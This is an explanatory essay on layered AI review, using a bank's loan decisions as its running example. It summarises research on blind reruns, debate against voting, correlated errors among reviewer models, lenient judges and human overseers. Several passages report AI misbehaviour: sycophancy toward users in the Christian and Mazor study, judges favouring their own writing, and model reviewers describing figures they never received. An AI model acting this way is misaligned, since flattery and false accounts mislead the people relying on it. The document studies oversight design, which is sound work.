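For bias, the closest equivalent to running the program is asking the primary model the same question without the information that should not matter. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 65 situations, such as whether to approve a loan, with the person's race and gender varied. A fresh copy of the model answered the same questions with race and gender removed.

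Stating race and gender moved GPT-4.1's log-odds of answering "yes" by 3.85 on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. A model that is already very sure can shift that far without changing its decision, so the figure shows sensitivity more than harm. Both models' answers also systematically favoured some groups.

Instructions reduced the differences between groups but moved the answers further from the blind copy's. Telling GPT-4.1 not to discriminate increased its average distance from the blind copy's answers from 3.85 to 4.85. Asking what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender increased the distance to 9.24. When the researchers showed it the blind copy's actual answer, the distance fell below 3.85, and neither model significantly favoured or disfavoured any group.

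This is the most direct evidence that new information can make a review for unequal treatment work. But it comes from two older models, and the researchers wrote the blind versions themselves. When GPT-4.1 had to decide whether to consult a blind copy, it did so in 24% of cases if told to ignore race and gender, and almost never if told not to discriminate. The blind versions it wrote often still contained words such as "he" or "she". A bank would need to build the blind rerun into the software rather than leave it to the model.

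The method worked less well for sycophancy. In 60 disputes between the user and another person, such as roommates who disagree about cleaning, the blind copy was not told which side the user was on. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it did not. The final answers still favoured the user, though much less than before. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that the primary model still had the information about the user's side, and this also biased how it judged the copy's answer.

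That suggests making the blind copy's answer final, as in the triage test where no agent received the patient's race. This takes one call instead of two. A second, unblinded call is useful mainly for measuring how much the information would have affected the answer.

### Debate against a vote

Even a review that helps may not be the best use of the extra computation. The usual alternative is a vote among several independent answers, which beat debate in the 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) repeated the comparison with 23 small open models. In each debate, three copies of a model answered, read each other's answers and revised twice. This produced nine answers, so the researchers compared each debate with a vote among nine. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

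| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| General knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on the last three tests, but it never clearly beat the vote, and it scored lower than the vote on common sense. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because every copy takes the others' answers as input. In a separate test of teams with different numbers of rounds, nearly all of the gain came from the first exchange.

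Mixing different models did not make debate better than voting. Teams of three different models scored 1.0 point lower when they debated than when the same models voted (95% confidence interval −1.6 to −0.5). Mixed teams overturned a wrong majority 64% of the time, compared with 43% for teams of identical copies, but the vote among nine apparently used the models' different strengths at least as well as debate did.

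Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that could make debate look worse than it is in other experiments. Some discussions grew too long for the software running the models, and it cut them off without warning. Debate seemed to be 1.8 points worse than voting until they corrected this, after which the two were level.

Other comparisons had mostly similar results. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of debate's gains to the vote at the end. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a model that revised their answers alone did at least as well on hard questions as copies that debated.

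Debate sometimes improves the result. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o inferred product attributes that listings implied but did not state. Two copies debating for five rounds got 87.9% right, compared with 86.7% for a vote among ten answers. Two-round debates among three to five copies scored between 85.2% and 86.8%, so the advantage depended on how the debate was set up. Debate may also be more useful when the final judge is weaker than the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found gains on code and logic once the judge was capable enough (*When does debate help a weak judge?*).

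### Advice and forecasts

Voting requires answers that can be counted, so it doesn't work for written advice. Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, compared three kinds of AI feedback on 44 economics papers that each pool the results of earlier studies. One report came from a single pass by a leading model, and the other two came from debate systems that the researchers had built and expected to win. The papers' authors ranked the three reports without knowing which was which.

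On average, the authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places higher than one debate system (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 higher than the other (0.16 to 0.95), even though the second system used about 30 times as many tokens. All reports had the same template and a similar length, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The rankings measure how useful the reports seemed to the authors, who may not have welcomed the harshest criticism, even if it was sound.

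Havranek and Irsova also had AI judges rank the reports. Gemini, whose model family wrote none of them, ranked the expensive debate system first. A developer testing the systems with an AI judge would have concluded that the debate was worth paying for.

Discussion helped somewhat more in forecasting. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three models forecast 202 events, read each other's reasoning and forecast again. When the three models were different but had the same information, the error of the group's middle forecast fell by 4% (*p* = 0.017), measured by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Discussion among three copies of one model did not reduce the error.

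The evidence for that 4% is fairly weak. The researchers tested four arrangements without adjusting for the number of tests, and the usual correction would require a *p*-value below 0.0125. They also didn't test whether three more independent forecasts, at a similar cost, would have helped as much. Discussion may not be the main benefit of using different models, because before any discussion the mixed groups' error was already 5% to 8% lower than that of the groups of identical copies.

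Averaging forecasts without discussion gives a similar gain. In *Run agents twice for fun and profit*, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, reports results on 1,367 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.130 on each of two runs, measured by Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities. Averaging the forecasts from four runs, those two plus one each by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, gave a score of 0.125, which is also about 4% better. One Opus run costs about 55 cents per question, so this small gain is expensive too.

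Having a stronger model grade other models' answers can cost much more than averaging their scores. In *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026), three cheap models picked out relevant studies for 28 medical reviews. Averaging their scores cost about $111 in total and saved 61% to 68% of the reading, while still finding 95% of the relevant studies. Having a stronger model grade the three answers cost about $1,613 and saved 53% to 59%. The models date from 2024, so the prices are out of date, but a newer grading model would still add another round of reading.

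### What averaging does to bias

Voting and averaging work because independent errors partly cancel out, but they don't remove a shared bias. Suppose the bank's primary model gives each loan file a score that is the sum of its fair score, an amount *b* that depends on the owner's address, and independent random noise with standard deviation σ. The average of *n* scores still contains all of *b*, while the standard deviation of the noise falls to σ/√*n*. Averaging four scores per file therefore halves the noise but leaves a three-point address penalty unchanged.

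Averaging should still make some decisions fairer. If twins end up with different outcomes because the model is inconsistent, averaging will bring their outcomes closer together. That could apply to many of the unequal pairs in Arslan's hospital experiment. A bank could score a few hundred files twice to find out how much of its problem is noise before it pays for a reviewer.

### The conditions for a useful reviewer

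These experiments suggest that a reviewer improves the result only when it has information the primary model lacked, it raises few false alarms, the system acts on its flags, and the first answers leave room for improvement. The evidence for each condition is much stronger in mathematics, code and factual questions than for bias.

| Condition | Mathematics, code and facts | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
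| New information | Program runs, database values and algebra checks all helped | A blind copy's answer helped two older models, and a model trained on real results reduced a planted bias |
| Few false alarms | Several experiments counted false alarms and the damage they caused | Studies of decisions about people rarely count them |
| Flags acted on | Measured directly, with very different rates | Measured for the blind copy's answers |
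| Room for improvement | Gains were small or absent where models were already accurate | Seen with AI judges, but hardly tested on decisions about people |

A reviewer can improve results without new information, as self-review did for the AI judges that Yin and colleagues tested. But those judges were often already capable of answering correctly, whereas the successful tests on decisions about people relied on a comparison with a blind answer or with real outcomes.

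The chemistry study shows that the benefit of checking depends strongly on how many errors there are to fix. Database checks cut Qwen3-235B's wrong formulas from 46% to 1%, while GPT-5.5, which started at 1%, did not improve significantly. But a high error rate isn't enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong and did not improve, because it wrote them with subscript characters that the checking program could not read. A bias reviewer may have almost no bias to remove, as in the hiring decisions that Vohra and Ravikiran collected.

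The false alarm rate is the least tested condition for bias, and blind reruns would produce many false alarms. Suppose the owner's name changes the bank's decision on 20 of 1,000 applications, and another 40 decisions change on any rerun because the model is inconsistent. A blind rerun would then flag about 60 applications, two-thirds of them by chance. If loan officers had to reread every flagged file, most of that rereading would be wasted. Running each version several times would reduce the false alarms, but five runs of each would take ten calls per application instead of one.

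## Do more layers of AI review add protection?

If one reviewer misses too many errors, the bank could add a second one after it. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the wrong decisions. If the second reviewer catches 80% of what the first let through, only 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the wrong decisions get past both, and a third reviewer with the same catch rate would bring that below 1%.

This multiplication works only if the reviewers miss errors independently, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss an error that the first missed. Two models that read the same file and learned from much the same text may well miss the same errors.

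### How shared misses weaken the second check

Let *m* be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same errors. The share of errors that gets past both is

*m*² + ρ·*m*·(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.6, this gives 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136. The two reviewers together miss 13.6% of the errors, more than three times the 4% the bank hoped for.

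| Correlation between misses | Errors that both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 16% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% |

The last column shows what the bank gains by paying for a second reviewer. At a correlation of 0.6, a reviewer that catches 80% of errors on its own catches only 32% of the errors that the first check misses.

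Misses can overlap even if the two models have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 80% of errors are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while 20% are hard and each reviewer misses 80% of those. Each reviewer misses 20% of errors overall, and 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13% of errors are missed by both, almost the same as in the example with a correlation of 0.6. A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce this only to about 10%.

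Unequal treatment is an extreme case of an error that is hard to detect. A single file rarely shows it, so a tenth reviewer reading that file has no better evidence than the first.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

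Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. A bank that picks the two best models from different companies may therefore get less independence than it expects. Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two models that both answer a question correctly will appear to share an error if the key is wrong.

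*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper from the research outfit Future Shock, argues that models mostly fail together because the same questions are hard for all of them. Across 27,842 questions, the median chance-corrected agreement between models was 0.498. After Zinner adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop suggests that this explanation is right. In a newer test with ten models, a small positive correlation remained between models from different families.

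Two reviewers may miss the same error because it is hard to detect or because they learned the same prejudice. The bank's total of missed errors is the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A model from a different developer might not share the prejudice, but it is less likely to help with an error that is hard for every model. Zinner also found that the groups of models that failed together hardly ever matched the developers' model families, and concluded that "a vendor count is not an independence count".

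Zinner's results don't support better evidence as the remedy for hard cases. Zinner predicted that giving the models different evidence would help more than replacing one of them, but two tests suggested the opposite. The replacements changed several things besides the developer, so it's unclear what made them better. Zinner also found that severely conflicting instructions made joint failure more than four times as common. Two reviewers working from the same badly written fairness policy could fail together because of the policy alone.

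A second working paper, Zinner's *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), shows how average accuracy can hide failures that models share. Eight models tried to repair corrupted records, either all working from the same corrupted version of a record or each from its own. The average failure rate was nearly the same, 59.9% with the shared version and 59.2% with separate ones. But all eight models failed on 7.0% of records with the shared version and 4.6% with separate ones. If the models had failed independently, they would all have failed on at most about 1.5% of records. The result did not meet the study's own standard for confirmation, so the increase from 4.6% to 7.0% is only suggestive.

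### When the reviewer prefers familiar writing

A reviewer may also favour text that resembles its own. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues that paired responses of equal quality, so any consistent preference a model showed for its own response had to be bias. Across 20 models, the more capable models were no less biased, and on some comparisons they were more biased. Scoring each response on several separate criteria reduced the bias by about 31.5% on average.

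This seems to contradict Guey and Bougault, who found little or no self-preference when models accepted or rejected corrections, but the tasks were different. A model can check whether an edit removed every comma, but when two responses are equally good, it can choose only by style and habit. Bias review is often closer to the second case.

Tech Times also describes "preference leakage", which occurs when one model is trained on another's output and the other model later judges it. The judge then tends to reward its own style in the trained model's text. The two can be the same model, a model and its descendant, or two members of one family. Using a reviewer from another family should reduce this, but developers rarely disclose whose output they trained on, so a bank can't easily check for it.

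### Eight reviewers for the same paper

Scientific peer review is good for studying layered review because conferences keep records of what several human reviewers thought at each stage. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, December 2026) tested eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. The models reviewed the papers separately, read the authors' replies, discussed the papers and passed their reviews to a model acting as area chair, the role responsible for recommending acceptance or rejection.

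A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But all eight models together were only as accurate as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Their combined reviews also left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

The low value of the panel follows from the correlation. If *n* equally accurate reviewers have errors with correlation ρ, their average score is as accurate as that of

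*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ)

independent reviewers. For eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, this is 8/3.1, or about 2.6. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of models would be worth more than 3.3 independent reviewers. The human reviewers' errors were probably somewhat correlated too, which would put the actual correlation between the models a little higher.

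*When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that after the models read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but agreed no better with the human scores. The researchers tried six remedies, including choosing more diverse models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both made the models' judgements independent again and improved the panel's scores.

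Human panels have a similar problem. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites research on review panels at the US National Institutes of Health, which found that discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced agreement between them.

The area-chair test makes AI reviews look worse than it should. Nine models decided on each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews, so reading them made it easier for a model to match those decisions. A fairer comparison would use reviews by other people who had no part in the original decision.

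Human judgement is also an uncertain standard. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) recounts an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which two human committees disagreed on about half of the accepted papers. Noise in the human scores would make any two reviewers' errors look correlated, whether the reviewers were people or models, but it doesn't easily explain why the models' errors were so much more correlated than the human reviewers'. The figure for missed weaknesses is harder to interpret because it doesn't count sound criticisms that only the models raised.

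Some researchers rate AI reviews much more highly. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared them with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. Human reviewers made more detailed and varied points about 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, while editors of a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

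One AI review can be better than one human review even if seven more AI reviews add little. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares human and AI reviews from another conference and describes a "hivemind effect", in which AI reviewers agree too much about each paper and write similar things about different papers.

Mixing models could even make one kind of bias spread further. *Contagion Networks* (2026) treats an evaluator's preference as an infection that passes from agent to agent, and claims that it spreads more widely in networks of mixed models than in uniform ones. This is possible in principle, since identical models start with the same preferences and have fewer new ones to pick up from each other. But a preference can spread without making any decision wrong, so the claim is a reason to test a mixed network rather than avoid one.

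### Reviewers that approve almost everything

Extra layers of review add little protection if every reviewer is lenient. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured leniency in *Beyond Consensus*, a paper unrelated to the Korean essay study of the same name. Models wrote comments to help students fix 366 faulty Python programs, and 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts had labelled the comments from six of the models that wrote them, spending about 200 hours on the five that were new.

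Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with exactly these rates would be right 91% of the time, slightly less than the 92.5% it would get by approving everything.

The strictest judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 53.5% of the invalid comments and rejected 16.2% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 comments, it would catch 40 of the 75 invalid ones and wrongly reject 150 of the 925 valid ones. A developer who used it as a reviewer would get nearly four false alarms for every invalid comment it caught.

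A majority vote among the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. If each judge had independently caught a quarter of them, at least seven would have rejected the same invalid comment only about 4% of the time. The judges therefore tended to reject the same obvious errors, and nearly all of them missed most of the others. Rejecting a comment when as few as four judges objected still let 95.5% of the valid comments pass, but it raised the share of invalid comments caught to only 30.9%.

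The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer work on peer review has also found lenient models. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that model reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that they had not received. When given the figures, they gave slightly higher scores and detected fewer errors. Leniency is not universal, though. In Tanveer's experiment, self-review was too strict and rejected 35% of right answers.

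### Can models judge safety research?

AI companies may eventually want models to review AI safety research, much of which has no right answer to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models choose between two proposals for safety research. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with labels from experienced researchers.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so nearly all the models were statistically close to guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has too few pairs to show reliably which model judges best.

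People found the task hard too. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs. Baig and colleagues then had each researcher discuss the proposals with a partner and kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about, which raised agreement to 68%. Dropping pairs with similar scores raised it to 77%. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between people who had not talked to each other, so the increase can't simply reflect partners settling on a shared opinion, as may have happened on the health panels. The discussions also exposed clear misreadings of the proposals.

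Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs were all part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. This could be a correctable tendency rather than a lack of ability. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. A judge that could look up earlier work might well do better.

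Models do much better at research tasks with measurable results. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model outdid human experts at designing experiments whose outcomes the researchers could measure. As with code review, the important difference may be whether anyone can check the judgement.

### Does a person at the end solve the problem?

Many designs end with a human overseer, who must decide whether to trust the models. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple ways of helping people make this decision and found no overall benefit from either.

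Recchia and colleagues first reanalyzed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. In the part of the study that tested factual knowledge, participants did best when they didn't question the model at all. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human messages, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Harder questions may lead to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

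Having a person answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest stops working as oversight as models improve. Suppose the person knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Together they get 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 82% right, 12 points better than the model alone. If the model improves until it can correctly answer every question the person can, the person adds nothing, and every remaining error goes unnoticed.

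In the first new experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. A second group, which also read the model's arguments for both answers, reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The arguments may have prevented some of the drop in accuracy, but they didn't make people more accurate than the model.

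In the main experiment, 106 freelancers worked on 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They read GPT-4's answer to each question and could check it online for as long as they liked. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but this gave them no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

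The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Both models are old. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested two simple methods and that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate ones, such as debates with several rounds. For the bank, the increase in confidence is the most worrying result. A loan officer who reads a model's decision, a reviewer's approval and some supporting material could easily become more confident without becoming more accurate.

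### Measure what gets past every layer

A bank can estimate the overlap between two reviewers by giving both the same set of known errors and counting those that both miss. If the set has 50 errors and each reviewer misses 10, about two errors would get past both if the misses were independent. If seven do, the correlation is roughly 0.6. Chance would produce an overlap of seven or more only about once in 8,000 trials. A strong overlap is therefore much easier to detect than a small change in accuracy, and the pilot tests of reviewers were often too small to show such a change.

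Collecting 50 real errors takes a while, since a primary model that is 95% accurate makes that many in about 1,000 decisions. The bank could plant errors instead, but those may be easier to catch than the ones a model makes, which would make both reviewers look better than they are. To test for unequal treatment, the bank would use paired cases and count the pairs that are still treated unequally after the last layer.

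Each reviewer should also form an opinion before reading the other's. Newsroom America similarly advises newsrooms that check a story with several models to have each model assess it separately against the original evidence before comparing the results. The bank can still hold a discussion afterwards, and a record of the first opinions will let it check whether the discussion corrected errors or just removed disagreement.

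### Decide who can overrule whom

When two reviewers disagree, the bank needs a rule for what to do. It can act if either reviewer raises a flag, or only if both do. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct decisions. The table gives the combined rates, first for independent reviewers and then for reviewers whose misses and false flags are each correlated at 0.6.

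| Rule | Errors missed, independent | Errors missed, correlated | Right decisions flagged, independent | Right decisions flagged, correlated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either flag is enough | 4.0% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 6.9% |
| Both must flag | 36.0% | 26.4% | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Correlation removes much of the extra detection that the first rule is meant to provide and much of the protection against false alarms intended from the second.

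Whether the first rule is worth using depends on how many errors the primary model makes. If it makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, a second correlated reviewer catches about three more and adds about 18 false alarms. That may be acceptable if a person rereads every flagged file, but if a flag automatically changes the decision, the second reviewer could easily do more harm than good.

In a chain of models, the last model's output often becomes the decision by default. The order of the models largely determined accuracy in the six-model chain that Wang and colleagues tested, so a developer who leaves the order to chance is also choosing the decision-maker at random. The bank should name the model or person with the final say, and specify which objections they may dismiss and whether they must record a reason.

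### Record what became of each flag

The bank can't tell where a review failed from a count of flags alone. For each flag, it needs to know whether anyone acted on it, who made the final decision, and whether any change was right. The log should also include decisions that no reviewer flagged, because checking a sample of those is the only way to find errors that every layer missed.

The bank can use these records to calculate how much protection it gets. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the errors it examines, but it examines only half of the decisions and the primary model acts on a third of its flags. Then about 13% of errors (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.33) lead to any change, and some of those changes will be wrong. Listing this reviewer as an 80% safeguard in a risk report would overstate its effect at least sixfold.

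A reviewer that the primary model may call but seldom does, like the blind copy that GPT-4.1 rarely consulted in Christian and Mazor's experiment, should count for even less. So should a dashboard that nobody reads. The bank should give a reviewer no credit in its risk estimate until the log shows that the reviewer runs and that someone acts on its flags.

### Audit groups as well as single decisions

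A reviewer that can't reliably find individual errors may still be able to estimate how many there are. Jain and colleagues use this relationship. Let *g* be the share of outputs that are right, *v*⁺ the share of right outputs that a judge approves, and *v*⁻ the share of wrong outputs that it catches. The judge's overall approval rate is then

*P* = *g*·*v*⁺ + (1 − *g*)·(1 − *v*⁻).

If the bank knows *v*⁺ and *v*⁻ from a labelled sample, it can solve for *g*. For example, if a lenient judge with *v*⁺ = 0.96 and *v*⁻ = 0.25 approves 90% of a batch, then 0.90 = 0.96·*g* + 0.75·(1 − *g*), which gives *g* = 0.71. In that case, 29% of the batch would be wrong.

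A change of one percentage point in the approval rate changes the estimate of *g* by nearly five points. Jain and colleagues make this estimate more stable by fitting the rates of all 14 judges together and using human labels for some of the writers. Their largest error in estimating a writer's accuracy was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. The method assumes that a judge's rates stay the same from one writer to the next, but Reitich's experiment showed how much such rates can change with the models involved.

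For a fairness audit, the bank would need to measure the judge's rates separately for each group of applicants. If the judge is more lenient towards decisions about one group, using a single pair of rates for all groups would hide a real gap or create a false one. Paired cases are a useful second check because they measure the gap without relying on any judge's opinion.

### Why keep a layer that only detects?

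A reviewer that cannot change decisions cannot directly damage any, so its disruption rate is zero and the break-even problem doesn't apply. The bank can tolerate more false alarms as long as someone has time to sort through them. The reviewer can also run on past decisions, where delay doesn't matter, and on samples large enough to reveal unequal treatment.

Peer review offers two large-scale examples. King and Worthington describe how the AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* describes a project in which a model commented on more than 20,000 human reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The reviewers could ignore the comments, so the model's role was advisory, with a person in the role of the primary model. Wei and colleagues likewise consider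 current AI reviews useful for raising concerns, but advise against letting a panel of models score papers without a person involved.

At the bank, a detecting layer might rerun a sample of each month's applications under different names and report the gap in rankings to the compliance team. This would help the applicants in that sample only if someone reopened their files. But if the gap grew after an update to the primary model, the team could restore the earlier version or remove names before the model reads the files. For this to work, the bank has to decide in advance how large a gap requires action and who has the authority to stop the ranking.
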